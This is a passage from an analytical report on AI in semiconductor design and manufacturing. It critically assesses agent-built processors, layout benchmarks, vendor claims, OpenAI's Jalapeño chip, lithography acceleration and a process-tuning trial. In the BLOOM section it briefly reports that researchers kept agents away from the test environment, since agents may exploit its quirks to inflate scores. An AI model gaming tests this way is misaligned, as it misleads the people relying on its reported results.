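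Other mistakes became apparent only after synthesis or layout. The agent's first circuits for passing results between pipeline stages often made some paths too long, which it noticed only in the timing results. It could also misread the cause, as when it reasoned that fewer dependent lines of code would mean a shorter path through the chip. Having fewer dependent lines makes many programs run faster, but it doesn't necessarily shorten paths in a circuit. Each fix changes the RTL code, so the functional tests have to run again.

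A faulty specification can waste even more work. TechSpot's *AI agents design new CPU architecture that's over 4x more efficient* (2026) describes Frostbite, a processor from the start-up Architect Labs. The agents' first specification ran to 141 pages, but the team deleted it after the first circuit design showed that many of its numbers were physically impossible.

### Early systems

The first language-model systems left more of the decisions to people. In Chip-Chat, a proof of concept described by Eland and colleagues, an engineer developed hardware code in conversation with a model, which revised the code in response to feedback. The model had trouble keeping track of the design over a long conversation. Eland and colleagues' own system, NL2GDS, asks the user questions about the design and then produces a layout, but they tested it mainly on small standard circuits.

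*Pushing the Limits of Machine Design* (2023) describes a program that built the logic of China's first QiMeng processor in five hours from examples of inputs and correct outputs, without a language model. The manufactured chip ran Linux and performed about as well as Intel's 80486SX, a processor from the early 1990s. People still had to decide what the processor should do, since the examples had to contain the right answers. *QiMeng* (2025) describes a wider framework with separate agents for hardware and software. The agents were eventually supposed to improve themselves in repeated rounds, but this had not yet been implemented.

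### The demonstrations of 2026

One objection to the VerCore result is that the underlying models may have seen open RISC-V processors in training. That objection applies less to Verkor's next demonstration, VerTQ. *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) describes VerTQ as an accelerator that compresses the data a language model stores about earlier text and calculates with the compressed data. Google had published the algorithm, but Krishna and colleagues knew of no existing hardware for it.

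The agents worked on VerTQ for 80 hours. Their instructions, about a page long, set the number formats, clock speed and target FPGA, and required them to leave out all error handling. They produced an FPGA layout that, according to the design tools, runs at 125 MHz. They tested the system on data from a small language model, but with a context of only 64 tokens, because Verkor had too few simulation servers for a longer one. Much of the debugging went into small numerical differences from the reference software. Most came from acceptable rounding, but one came from a badly inaccurate formula in the circuit that computes exponentials.

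In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, Hickey (2026) went further and submitted a design for manufacture. Over five weeks, Hickey used ordinary consumer subscriptions to direct a group of agents that wrote a RISC-V processor and its software. A proof checker verified part of the design against a formal specification, and equivalence checks compared it with the later netlist. In the first version submitted, 288 of the 902 one-bit storage elements came from code generated from checked proofs. The other 614 came from RTL code that agents wrote in the usual way, so the strongest guarantees covered about a third of the design by this measure. Hickey is a specialist in formal proof, which most users would not be. The paper appeared before the September manufacturing run, so it contains no measurements of a finished chip.

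Agents have also improved existing processors. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), a person proposed directions for extending a simple processor, and agents worked out the details. The agents produced 29 candidate designs. Of these, 27 went through simulation, six went through FPGA layout, and two were put on a real board.

In *From Seed to BLOOM*, Cui, Hermida-Rivera and colleagues (2026) had AI agents improve BOOM, a far more complex processor that engineers at Berkeley had developed for over a decade. The agents' version, BLOOM, does 85% more work per clock cycle, and its estimated clock speed is 27% higher. Together these make it an estimated 2.34 times as fast, though it takes up 33% more area. The researchers confirmed the work per cycle by running more than 30 trillion instructions on FPGAs that simulated the processor exactly. They also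 kept the agents away from the test environment, since agents may otherwise exploit its quirks to raise their scores.

BLOOM took less than a month of agent time, but the researchers spent many months designing the process that the agents followed. In the first version, agents always worked on the processor's worst bottlenecks, which hardly changed from one round to the next, so they neglected everything else. The second version assigned agents to 11 parts of the processor in turn.

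The agents tuned BLOOM on excerpts from the same set of programs the researchers used for the final test, so the gain on other software could be smaller. Frostbite, for example, was 6.02 times as energy-efficient as a conventional processor on the ten programs the agents had used for tuning, but 3.83 times on 15 programs they had not seen. Both figures come from simulation, and TechSpot notes that the conventional processor was modest.

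### Redwood and the Jetson comparison

Architect Labs' earlier design, Redwood, is an accelerator for running AI models in robots and drones. The company said in an August 2026 press release that two human architects wrote the specification, and that its AI system then produced all the RTL code, tests, formal checks and low-level software in under two weeks. When the specification changed, the system could usually produce and recheck new hardware within 48 hours. A small version runs language models on an FPGA at 250 MHz, and the company demonstrated it live at a chip design conference.

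Running real models on an FPGA is good evidence that the main functions work. The company also reports over 95% coverage for every block and no bugs in the first version it moved to the FPGA. These claims are harder to interpret because the same AI system wrote both the design and the tests.

The performance claim is much weaker. Architect Labs says Redwood would have 1.75 times the throughput of NVIDIA's Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots, and use 1.9 times less power. The Jetson figures are measurements, but the Redwood figures are a projection from the FPGA to Samsung's 8 nm process, as *Startup Architect Labs says its AI-designed chip beats NVIDIA's Jetson Orin Nano* (Buntz, 2026) explains. This requires estimating the clock speed and power of a chip that nobody has made. *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon* (Peddie, 2026) calls the project "a prototype and a projection". NVIDIA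 announced a faster Jetson that same week, for release in the first half of 2027.

The table compares the main demonstrations.

| Design | Human input | What the AI produced | Main check | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First QiMeng processor (2023) | Examples of correct behaviour | Circuit logic | Ran Linux | Manufactured |
| VerCore (March 2026) | 219-word document | Plan, RTL code, tests, layout | Comparison with Spike | Layout |
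| VerTQ (May 2026) | A page of instructions, a published algorithm | Architecture, RTL code, tests, FPGA layout | Comparison with reference software | FPGA layout |
| Hickey's processor (August 2026) | Goals and regular decisions from one specialist | Proofs, software, RTL code | Proofs and equivalence checks | Submitted for manufacture |
| Redwood (August 2026) | Specification by two architects | RTL code, tests, low-level software | Simulation, formal checks, FPGA runs | Running on an FPGA |
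| BLOOM (November 2026) | A mature processor, months of process design | Changes to the RTL code | Standard programs, run in full | Simulated on FPGAs |
| Frostbite (November 2026) | 25 test programs | Architecture, RTL code, layout | 15 unseen programs | Layout |

None of the language-model designs in the table has come back from a factory with published measurements.

### What one chosen success proves

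A working design shows that a system can produce one from a given specification with a given amount of human help, but not how often it succeeds. Verkor tried its second system on many tasks and published four of the designs but did not say how many attempts failed. A system that succeeds 10% of the time has an 88% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts. Even a success on the only attempt would be weak evidence of reliability, because a system with a 5% success rate would still succeed on its first attempt one time in 20.

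Verkor has said it will release VerCore's code and layout scripts, which would let outsiders look for bugs. But measuring a success rate requires tests that count every attempt, as AIChipBench does. Such tests are still rare. The survey *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes the evaluation of design agents on AI accelerators as scarce.

### Controlled tests of layout work

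*PDAGENT-BENCH* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on physical design, the steps from netlist to layout. Ten of its 353 tasks involve running the whole layout process. The table gives the best model's score on the other 343, with one try per task.

| Task | Number | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Answer basic questions | 90 | 82.6% |
| Read tool reports | 11 | 74.6% |
| Find the cause of a problem | 21 | 76.2% |
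| Analyse timing | 11 | 72.7% |
| Write equivalence-checking scripts | 22 | 81.8% |
| Write scripts for late corrections | 10 | 50.0% |
| Write scripts for Synopsys's layout tool | 88 | 45.5% |
| Write scripts for Cadence's layout tool | 90 | 42.2% |

The models had more trouble with operating the tools than with the subject itself. In about 92% of the failed scripts, they chose the right command but got its settings wrong or left them out. Eland and colleagues had a similar problem with an open-source layout tool that has about 800 settings, and dealt with it by giving the model the relevant documentation.

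Li, Chen and colleagues also conclude that models read reports much better than they diagnose problems, but the models scored nearly the same on both tasks. The strongest models tested, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are no longer the newest, so current models may do better.

An agent without extra help failed in the first steps of the whole layout process. The researchers then gave it a library of scripts and advice from senior engineers. With the library, it met the timing targets and removed all violations of the manufacturing rules on the three designs they describe in most detail, which have 15,000 to 35,000 cells. The test did not compare the finished layouts with their netlists, so it could have missed a wrong connection. The agent's improvement with the library suggests that some of the skill in a successful demonstration may come from instructions that engineers wrote beforehand.

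Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *ICLayout-Bench*, tested newer models on custom layout, in which the agent arranges individual transistors instead of ready-made cells. The benchmark has 165 tasks, and the researchers ran seven models on 40 of them. A layout scores zero if it breaks a manufacturing rule, does not match the circuit or fails to work in simulation. Otherwise,

score = 100 × c₁^w₁ × c₂^w₂ × …,

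where each c measures how nearly the layout meets one target, up to a maximum of 1, and the weights w add up to 1. A layout that meets every electrical target but takes up twice the target area, with a weight of 0.25 on area, scores 100 × 0.5^0.25, or about 84. Beating one target cannot make up for missing another.

GPT-6 Astra had the highest average on the 21 public tasks, 80.3, and GPT-6.1 Sol had the highest on the 19 private tasks, 67.0. The lowest averages were 4.2 on the public tasks and 1.4 on the private ones. Scores may be lower on the private tasks because models saw some of the public circuits in training, but the private set also has a different mix of circuits, which could explain the gap. More reasoning did not always help, and Astra's public average fell from 80.3 to 77.2 at a higher reasoning setting.

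When all seven models laid out the same small amplifier at their high setting, five layouts passed. GLM-5.3 Flash's layout broke manufacturing rules and did not match the circuit. GPT-6 Luna's layout passed both of those checks but failed when a tool next tried to calculate the electrical effects of its wires. The researchers did not score a human engineer's layouts, so the results rank the models but don't show how close they are to professional work.

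### Companies automating the whole flow

Architect Labs, whose backers include Google's Jeff Dean, raised $24 million in June 2026 (Dina, 2026, *Architect Labs raises $24M for AI custom chip design*). It wants customers to be able to bring a computing task and receive a chip for it without having their own design team. So far it has shown Redwood on an FPGA and Frostbite in simulation.

Ricursive Intelligence, founded by AlphaChip's lead researchers, has released a language model that scored 80.5% on a test of agents' coding and computer use. *Introducing Ripple-65B Preview, a Frontier Open-Weight Model* says a variant of the model powers the company's chip design platform, but presents no chip design.

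Cognichip launched a set of models and agents for chip engineering in September 2026. Its product chief says in Tom's Hardware's *Cognichip reveals how its new AI-assisted program can slash chip design times* that the company has more than ten million training samples and that the system can write, check and optimise RTL code. These are descriptions of a product, not test results. Established vendors are also selling agents, such as Synopsys with its Autopilot platform (Downing, 2026, *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*).

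Verkor predicted in March 2026 that systems like its own would let teams finish the most complex chips in three to six months instead of 18 to 36. Two months later, it reported that human review had become the main bottleneck. The only remedy its engineers had found was to have human designers think through the power, performance and area limits before the agents started.

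## What chip companies and tool vendors report from production use

Established design software companies, led by Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA, had AI products in commercial use well before the start-ups' demonstrations. Chip companies have been able to buy AI that tunes tool settings since about 2020, and in 2026 all three vendors promoted agents that take on longer tasks. Most published results come from the vendors or from customers featured in their announcements.

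### How the commercial optimisers work

A design tool has many settings, such as how densely to pack the cells, and the best values differ from block to block. Engineers traditionally find them through experience and trial and error. DSO.ai from Synopsys and Cerebrus from Cadence automate the trials. An engineer gives the program a design and its targets. The program runs the ordinary synthesis and layout tools many times with different settings, and measures power, performance and area (PPA) after each run. It learns which settings tend to give good results and uses that to choose the next batch of settings to try.

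According to youngju.dev (2026), a personal technology blog, Cerebrus runs Cadence's standard tools for synthesis, layout and timing analysis, and can tune thousands of settings at once. Ten settings with four values each give about a million combinations (4^10). If each run took 12 hours and a company could do 50 at a time, trying them all would take about 29 years. A search that found a good combination in 200 runs would take two days.

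There is often no single best result. According to SemiWiki, the first version of DSO.ai showed engineers measures such as timing and leakage (the power that transistors waste when idle) for each layout, and the engineers then chose a layout.

Synopsys' *How AI Revolutionized EDA Tools and Silicon Chip Design* (2023) credits the idea for DSO.ai to three of the company's engineers, Joe Walston, Stelios Diamantidis and Thomas Andersen, who wanted to use reinforcement learning in design tools after AlphaGo beat the Go master Lee Sedol in 2016. Andersen led the team that brought DSO.ai to market, and the company announced it in March 2020, according to Synopsys' *Understanding the Role of AI in Chip Design* (2021). Samsung's factory later produced a working chip that DSO.ai had optimised. Semiconductor Engineering's *Raising the Bar with the Next Generation of AI for Chip Design* called it the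 first such chip, as far as its writer knew.

These optimisers carry little risk, because the ordinary tools still produce the layout and the usual final checks still apply. A bad choice of settings normally wastes a run rather than producing a faulty chip. This low risk probably helped them reach commercial use years before agents that write RTL code.

### What the reported gains are compared with

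According to youngju.dev, Cadence reports that Cerebrus improves power, performance and area (PPA) by 10% to 20% and takes a third of the time a human engineer would need. A 10% gain in PPA could mean 10% less power at the same speed and area, or a smaller gain in each. The time could be the engineer's working hours or the days until the layout is finished.

The number of runs also affects the result. Suppose that the power used by layouts made with random settings has a standard deviation of 3% around the average. The best of 10 random runs would use about 4.6% less power than average, and the best of 200 would use about 8.2% less. A program that makes 200 runs would therefore beat an engineer who makes 10 by more than three percentage points, even if it learned nothing. To show that learning helps, a vendor would have to compare its optimiser with the same number of runs at random settings.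 A customer may not care whether the gain comes from learning or from extra runs, since a few hundred extra runs can cost less than an engineer's time, but a simple script could provide some of the same benefit.

The choice of published case studies also favours the product, because neither vendors nor customers have much reason to publicise a disappointing trial. Cadence's case studies feature Samsung Foundry, Renesas and NXP. That list shows that serious companies found the software worth using, but not how many of their blocks improved or how many other companies tried it and stopped.

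AMD has reported some of the largest gains. In January 2026, Synopsys (2026) announced that the World Economic Forum had honoured both companies for their use of AI, and listed these results at AMD:

| Measure | Reported change |
|---|---|
| Productivity in design and verification | About doubled |
| Range of designs explored | 25% wider |
| Overall design costs | Cut by a factor of five |
| Time to final approval of the design | Halved |

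These figures are unlikely to describe the same work. If productivity means output per engineer, doubling it halves labour costs. For total costs to fall by a factor of five, all other costs, such as computing and software licences, would have to fall by at least 80%. The cost figure may refer to a narrower task than the whole design.

Synopsys lists the results without a comparison group, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement would have happened anyway. AMD's engineers probably had faster computers, newer versions of the ordinary tools and experience from their previous chips, and each of these could have shortened the work. The report is still good evidence that a large chip company uses the software on real projects and is satisfied with it, and Samsung's chip is evidence that a layout tuned this way can work once manufactured.

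A chip company could test the optimiser by choosing blocks in advance, laying out each one with and without it, allowing the same computing time for both layouts, and reporting every result. Google's blind ranking of layouts for 20 TPU blocks came close to this, but Google did not publish the underlying measurements.

### Tuning a tool and replacing its core

Andersen, now head of AI at Synopsys, reportedly said in 2026 that reinforcement learning in core algorithms "hasn't really panned out". The original source of the quotation is unclear, so it deserves little weight by itself. The remark doesn't contradict Andersen's work on DSO.ai, which operates outside the core algorithms.

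A tool's core algorithm does its main calculation, such as where to move cells during placement. An analytical placer can directly calculate which way to move each of a million cells, so a learned policy has to compete with a fast and accurate method. But no formula links a tool's settings to the finished layout's power or timing, so the only way to measure their effect is to run the tools for hours. A program that spends a few minutes learning from earlier runs can therefore save a lot of time.

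Rob Knoth of Cadence makes a similar distinction in Semiconductor Engineering's *The Limits Of AI’s Role In EDA Tools*. He argues that computing the answer is very effective when engineers have the mathematics and physics to describe a system. He describes reinforcement learning as a way to help one engineer handle a larger part of a chip, for example by applying a recipe that worked on one block to another. AlphaChip uses reinforcement learning for a core step, placement. Google uses it to design its TPUs, but on public designs it usually performed worse than conventional placement programs.

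In the same article, Michal Siwinski of Arteris, which sells ready-made chip components, says almost every modern tool now uses some AI in place of older rules of thumb. Amit Gupta of Siemens EDA describes software that looks for very rare failures caused by small variations in manufacturing. A "six-sigma" failure happens about once in a billion cases, so engineers would need billions of random simulations to find a few. The Siemens software trains a model on a small number of simulations, predicts the worst case and simulates that case to check. It repeats this for the second worst, the third worst and so on, retraining the model when a prediction is wrong. Gupta says the software can miss one or two cases, but he considers it much better than running hundreds of simulations and extrapolating.

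### The agents of 2026

Synopsys (2026) says its AI products started with reinforcement learning, moved on to generative AI and now include groups of coordinated agents. Cadence and Siemens also offer agents. Downing (2026), in *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026*, reports that the three companies mean different things by "autonomous" and that their agents "all answer to older tools", meaning that they operate conventional simulators and layout programs rather than replacing them.

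Even one company can use the word "autonomous" in different ways. Synopsys (2025) set out a scale for its agents in which level 2 covers single steps, level 3 covers complex work by several agents, and level 5 covers autonomous decision-making. Less than a year later, it described several products as "fully autonomous". People still set the goals for these products, so "fully autonomous" seems to mean that the agents can work for a long time without further instructions.

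| Product | What it does without step-by-step instructions | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Synopsys verification agent | Plans tests, works towards full coverage, traces failures | Customer trials in July 2026, release planned for the second half of the year |
| Synopsys workflows on Microsoft Discovery | Finds the causes of failures, tunes layouts | For evaluation only, on request |
| Synopsys Autopilot | Seven specialised agents work alongside a customer's own models and agents | General availability due by the end of 2026 |
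| GPT-Synopsys | Runs tools, interprets results, changes the design and tries again | In development, announced in September 2026 |

The most striking figures are for the verification agent. Synopsys (2026) reports that it produces checked RTL code up to 50 times faster and improves coverage by 20%. The agent breaks the verification goals into tasks and assigns them to specialised agents, which run the tools. In a footnote, Synopsys describes the baseline only as traditional verification without its agent technology. The 50-fold speedup is a best case, and a 20% improvement on 75% coverage could mean 90% if the increase is relative, or 95% if it is in percentage points. Without knowing the size of the design and its starting coverage, a company can't use these figures to predict results on its own chip.

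Synopsys also advertises up to three times the productivity for agents that design analogue circuits, which handle continuously varying signals. In another footnote, the company attributes this gain to its layout generator for such circuits, which the agents use. A customer who already has the layout generator might gain much less from adding the agents.

Synopsys (2026) reports that in early evaluations, its debugging workflow on Microsoft Discovery, Microsoft's platform for scientific and engineering agents, shortened debugging by 25% to 40%. These figures are more modest and more believable. For the layout workflow, Synopsys gives no figure and reports only "improved" results. If debugging took up 40% of verification, and verification took up half of the project, the faster debugging would shorten the whole project by 5% to 8%. AMD is evaluating the workflows for its next products, so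 its part in the announcement is not yet evidence from production use.

Outside Synopsys, less is known about how well the new agents perform. Futurum Group's *Synopsys, Cadence, and Siemens Take Agentic Chip Design Autonomous at DAC* reports that Cadence has completed its range with the agent product AuraStack, and that Siemens emphasises agents that check their own work. An agent that misreads the specification could still miss the error when it checks its work.

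GPT-Synopsys goes further in combining a general AI model with commercial tools. Synopsys (2026) announced that it had signed a multi-year agreement with OpenAI as preferred partners. 杨 (2026) reports in *OpenAI 同新思达成合作，共同开发 GPT-Synopsys 芯片设计模型*, on the Chinese news site DoNews, that OpenAI will license Synopsys's tools to develop a model that can use them expertly, and that the two companies will share the revenue. Engineers will be able to give agents a design goal and review the checked result. The arrangement addresses a weakness of layout agents, which in tests often chose the right command but got its settings wrong.

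Whether such products save time will depend largely on how long their output takes to review. Hanna Yip of the start-up Normal Computing suggests in Semiconductor Engineering judging a tool by whether it saves engineers more time than they spend reviewing its output. Suppose an agent saves ten hours on each task, and an engineer needs two hours to review the result. If one result in five contains an error that later takes 30 hours to sort out, the average saving drops from eight hours to two.

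NVIDIA supplies much of the software that the vendors' agents run on. It also uses chip design tools itself, and Futurum Group reports that it is deploying its own Vera processors to run them. Speeding up design tools with better hardware is different from using AI to design chips, although both can shorten a project. Synopsys reports that one of its circuit simulators runs about 18 times faster with NVIDIA's GPUs than on ordinary processors alone. This result is easier to interpret than most claims about agents because it compares the running time of one program on two kinds of hardware.

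### Jalapeño's nine months

The most prominent claim that AI has sped up a commercial chip project is about Jalapeño, OpenAI's first chip. Jalapeño is an accelerator for running language models, and OpenAI developed it with the chip company Broadcom. In June 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that the chip went from initial design to tape-out in nine months with help from OpenAI's own models. OpenAI believes this is the fastest development of any advanced, high-performance custom chip.

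Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, an article for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, count about 16 months from the first hiring to tape-out. That count is compatible with a nine-month design period. Tape-out was in November 2025, so the design period would have started around February 2025, after several months of recruiting and early work.

| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | Hiring and first design work |
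| About February 2025 | Start of OpenAI's nine-month count |
| November 2025 | Tape-out, including the packaging design |
| About May 2026 | Engineers start testing the first chips |
| August 2026 | First performance results; a revised version is in the factory |
| End of 2026 | Planned first deployment |
| Late 2027 | Most of the planned production |

The size of the time saving depends heavily on when the count starts. According to Semiconductor Engineering, a chip typically takes two to three years to get from idea to factory. Nine months is 63% shorter than a two-year project, but 16 months is only 33% shorter. The 16-month count is the fairer comparison because the two-to-three-year figure also includes early planning.

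OpenAI also described the nine months as "from design to production", which is misleading because they ended at tape-out, which comes before production. The period from the first hiring to the end of 2027 is about three and a half years. If the nine-month stage had taken 18 months, with everything else unchanged, the total would have been about a fifth longer.

Shan and colleagues report that a revised chip, which was in the factory in August, should do about 25% more work per watt than the first version, so some design work continued after the nine months.

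### What AI contributed to Jalapeño

OpenAI's engineers used AI to explore ways of building circuits, optimise arithmetic circuits, and shorten the cycle of designing, measuring and verifying circuits, according to OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026). Shan and colleagues report that, according to OpenAI, AI help made the matrix engines, which multiply large tables of numbers, 10% smaller and the SIMD units, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once, 8% smaller.

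These are the most specific figures for AI's contribution, but the baseline is weak. OpenAI said that timing and power also improved "over the initial blocks", so the comparison appears to be with the team's own earlier versions, which engineers would normally have improved even without AI. The saving for the whole chip is also smaller than 8% to 10%. If matrix engines covered 40% of the chip and SIMD units another 10%, the two savings would reduce its total area by 4.8%.

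The models available at the time probably limited what AI could do. OpenAI says that earlier generations of its models helped with the design, while its latest ones help to program the finished chip. Even the best model tested in 2025 failed most of the code-writing problems in NVIDIA's CVDP benchmark on its first try. AI could still have contributed a lot, since OpenAI's engineers could run the models repeatedly and check their work, but the benchmark results make it unlikely that AI designed most of the chip unaided.

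Jalapeño had several other advantages. OpenAI credits Broadcom's expertise in turning a design into silicon and the close cooperation between its own hardware and software engineers. Broadcom also supplied networking technology, and the electronics manufacturer Celestica helped with the circuit boards and racks. Shan and colleagues add that OpenAI spent heavily, made pragmatic design decisions and hired a very strong team. The team could design the chip from scratch, without having to support software written for an earlier one. It also chose a simpler memory system and on-chip network than competing accelerators have, which may have left less to design and verify.

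Money and access to AI are not enough to explain OpenAI's fast schedule. Shan and colleagues point out that Microsoft and Meta have worked on AI accelerators for much longer without getting their programmes off the ground. Both companies also have large budgets and could use language models. This makes OpenAI's team, design choices and partnership with Broadcom more plausible as major causes. Shan and colleagues nevertheless treat the schedule as proof that AI is speeding up chip design. The schedule is compatible with that, but it would look much the same whether AI had saved one month or five.

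OpenAI seems to have saved time without settling for a poor chip. In its tests on three public language models, Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt at peak throughput as systems with NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. Shan and colleagues watched test runs in OpenAI's laboratory, though OpenAI supplied the figures. They consider the comparison somewhat unfair, because Jalapeño has newer memory and will compete with Blackwell's successor, Rubin. They found that Jalapeño also produced more output per watt than Rubin did in its best public results.

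The evidence for AI's contribution is better in software. An accelerator needs small programs called kernels to carry out calculations such as matrix multiplication. OpenAI reports that, for selected parts of one model, kernels written by AI ran 1.5 to 1.8 times faster than existing ones written by human experts. Both ran on the same chip and did the same job, so the baseline is much clearer than for the nine-month schedule, although OpenAI chose which parts to report. Within two months, its team also used AI to get three models running well that were not in the original plan. Faster programming can bring a new chip into use sooner even if its design takes just as long.

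OpenAI has since applied its models to other companies' hardware. In November 2026, it described using its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, in work with AMD and to improve RISC-V processor designs. The AMD work could eventually be a better test than Jalapeño, because the results can be compared with AMD's existing designs and the work of its experienced engineers.

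## Trials and factory reports of AI in chip manufacturing

After tape-out, factories use machine learning to calculate the patterns that go onto the wafer, tune the machines that process it, and find defects.

### How factories correct for blurred light

A factory prints each layer of a chip by projecting the pattern of a mask onto a wafer coated with photoresist, which reacts where enough light reaches it. The shapes are so small that the light blurs them, and neighbouring shapes affect each other. *Advancements and challenges in inverse lithography technology* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual results: crowded lines and isolated lines come out with different widths, line ends are too short and corners are round. Engineers compensate by distorting the mask, for example by widening the end of a line into a hammerhead. Working out these distortions is called computational lithography.

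The standard method divides the edges of each shape into segments. A program simulates the printed pattern, measures how far each edge is from its intended position, moves the segments, checks that a mask maker could still produce the result, and repeats. A modern chip's layout has trillions of shapes, and NVIDIA estimates that a typical set of masks takes at least 30 million processor-hours, or over 12 days on 100,000 processors.

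Inverse lithography instead starts from the wanted pattern and works backwards. The program divides the mask into pixels and looks for the mask with the smallest

error = sum over all points of (printed − wanted)².

"Wanted" is 1 where the pattern should be and 0 elsewhere. The program estimates "printed" as 1/(1 + e^(−a(I − t))), where I is the light at that point, t is the level at which the photoresist reacts, and a sets how abruptly it reacts. Suppose t is 0.30 and a is 50. A point that should print but gets light of 0.25 has a printed value of 0.08, which adds 0.85 to the error. With light of 0.35, the value would be 0.92 and the error 0.006. The formula is smooth, so the program can calculate which way to change each pixel. But each pixel also affects the light at neighbouring points, so the program has to adjust all the pixels together over many rounds.

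Inverse lithography produces masks with curved shapes that print more accurately, but it typically takes about ten times as much computing as the standard method, and the masks are harder to make. Yang and colleagues report that factories have therefore mostly used inverse lithography on trouble spots rather than whole chips.

Neural networks can approximate parts of the calculation. Some predict the light on the wafer; Yang and colleagues cite one, TEMPO, that was up to 1,170 times as fast as a rigorous simulation. Others are trained on finished masks to predict new ones. In 2017, researchers at ASML, which makes lithography machines, trained a network to help place assist features, small extra shapes that sharpen the image but do not print on the wafer. Siemens describes a commercial system that trains models on inverse lithography masks and uses their predictions as a first draft, which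 a conventional program then optimises.

### Faster processors or machine learning?

NVIDIA's cuLitho is a software library that runs computational lithography on GPUs. *Transforming Computational Lithography with AC and AI* (Mukhopadhyay, Yang and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at NVIDIA and the Belgian research centre IMEC, gives the clearest account of where its speed comes from. The researchers corrected 25 test layouts for a 3 nm process, with 1.6 billion shapes in total. The table shows how many times as fast the GPUs were as ordinary processors, which corrected only for perfect focus in both cases.

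| Work done on the GPUs | GPUs alone | GPUs with machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Correct for perfect focus | 34 | 57 |
| Also correct for focus errors | 14 | 24 |

Most of the gain comes from the GPUs, which alone would cut a 100-hour job to 2.9 hours. Adding machine learning would cut it to 1.8 hours. Simulating the light takes up about half of the conventional program's running time, so making that step instant would only double the overall speed. NVIDIA therefore also had to rewrite the geometry calculations, which are much harder to run on GPUs.

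A machine learning network, trained on masks that had gone through 16 rounds of correction, predicts how far to move each edge. Its inputs are the wanted pattern, the light that an undistorted mask would produce, and the effect of mask changes on that light. The ordinary program starts from the predicted mask and needs half as many rounds. Because that program still finishes and checks the mask, a poor prediction should slow the work without making the mask less accurate. The masks were as accurate as those made without the network. The speedup doesn't include the time needed to train the network, but a factory can reuse the trained network for similar layouts in the same process.

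The researchers also printed real wafers. The new masks worked over a focus range of 80 nm, compared with 59 nm for the old ones, and the average error in printed widths fell from 3.7 to 3.0 nm. But only the new masks included a correction for focus errors, which takes too long on ordinary processors but was practical on fast hardware. The improvement therefore isn't evidence that the network finds better masks.

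Companies' own figures vary widely. Samsung reports a 20-fold gain in computational lithography performance with cuLitho and related software. 이 (2026), in *[세미콘 웨스트 2026]엔비디아·지멘스, 차세대 AI 칩 노광 연산 최대 12배 가속*, an article on the Korean news site ETNews, reports that Siemens has built cuLitho into its Calibre software and made lithography calculations up to 12 times as fast. Neither figure shows how much of the gain comes from machine learning and how much from faster processors.

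The reported gains at TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, vary widely with what is measured. In 2024, NVIDIA reported a 45-fold speedup in calculating curved masks in joint tests. In June 2026, NVIDIA (2026) reported a 20% to 50% improvement at TSMC in "cost effectiveness or cycle time" over ordinary processors, at the same cost of ownership.

The price of the hardware probably explains part of the difference. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues estimate that a 57-fold speedup cuts the cost of computing each layer by a factor of only 5.7. TSMC may also have moved only part of its work to GPUs, or used the extra speed for more exact calculations. NVIDIA's announcement doesn't explain the gap. The later figure is a better measure of what a factory gains because it includes cost.

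### The Lam Research trial

The most controlled study of AI in process tuning comes from Lam Research, which makes machines that etch holes and trenches into wafers using plasma, an electrically charged gas. Engineers have to find a recipe, a combination of settings such as pressure, power, gas flows and temperature. Each experiment on a real wafer costs more than $1,000, so they usually test only about a hundred of the trillions of possible recipes.

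That leaves very little data for machine learning. Semiconductor Engineering's *Balancing AI And Engineering Expertise In The Fab* calls this the "little data problem" and warns that an algorithm trained on so few examples tends to memorise them instead of learning a general rule.

*Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues, 2023) describes a game in which engineers and algorithms developed recipes for etching a deep, narrow hole in a simulated film of silicon dioxide. Each recipe had 11 settings, and the result had to meet targets on six measures, including the etch rate and the width of the hole. Players paid $1,000 for each recipe and another $1,000 for each batch they submitted. A random recipe had about a 1 in 33,000 chance of meeting every target.

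The human players included three senior engineers with more than seven years' experience and three juniors with less than one. They made quick progress at first, then struggled to meet all six targets at once. The seniors spent about half as much as the juniors for the same progress, and the best senior finished for $105,000.

The researchers then tried three versions of Bayesian optimisation, in which a statistical model chooses each new recipe. Each version began with 32 random recipes and no information about etching. The researchers ran each version 100 times and stopped any run whose cost reached $105,000. Only 13 of the 300 runs beat the expert. The researchers let one run continue past the limit, and it met the targets at a cost of $739,000.

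The algorithms did much better when they took over from the expert partway through. They received the expert's results so far and a narrower range for each setting. The narrower ranges alone raised a random recipe's chance of working to about 1 in 370. The researchers tested five handover points, from A (the earliest) to E.

| Share of runs cheaper than the expert | Algorithm 1 | Algorithm 2 | Algorithm 3 |
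|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm alone | Under 1% | 2% | 11% |
| Handover at point A | 20% | 43% | 42% |

All three algorithms did best when the expert handed over to them at the middle point, C. The third algorithm's median total cost was then $52,000, including what the expert had spent. An earlier handover gave the algorithms too little information, and by a later one the expert had already spent money on fine-tuning, which the algorithms did more cheaply. The engineers almost always changed only one or two settings at a time, while the algorithms changed many at once.

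The result is believable partly because it is unflattering to AI, but the halving of cost is less certain. The $105,000 figure comes from one run by one engineer. Kanarik and colleagues also identified the best handover point after testing all five. An engineer at work would have to guess it, and handing over at point A usually cost more than letting the expert finish.

The rules also put the algorithms at a disadvantage. The algorithms submitted one recipe at a time, at $2,000 each, while the engineers averaged four per batch, or $1,250 per recipe. Larger batches would have cost less per recipe but given the algorithms less feedback between choices. These figures exclude engineers' pay.

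The biggest limitation is the simulator. Kanarik and colleagues adjusted it until it qualitatively matched real experiments, but a real machine changes as its parts wear, and real wafers differ from one another. The researchers expect such noise and drift to affect the best handover point.

### From the simulator to real wafers

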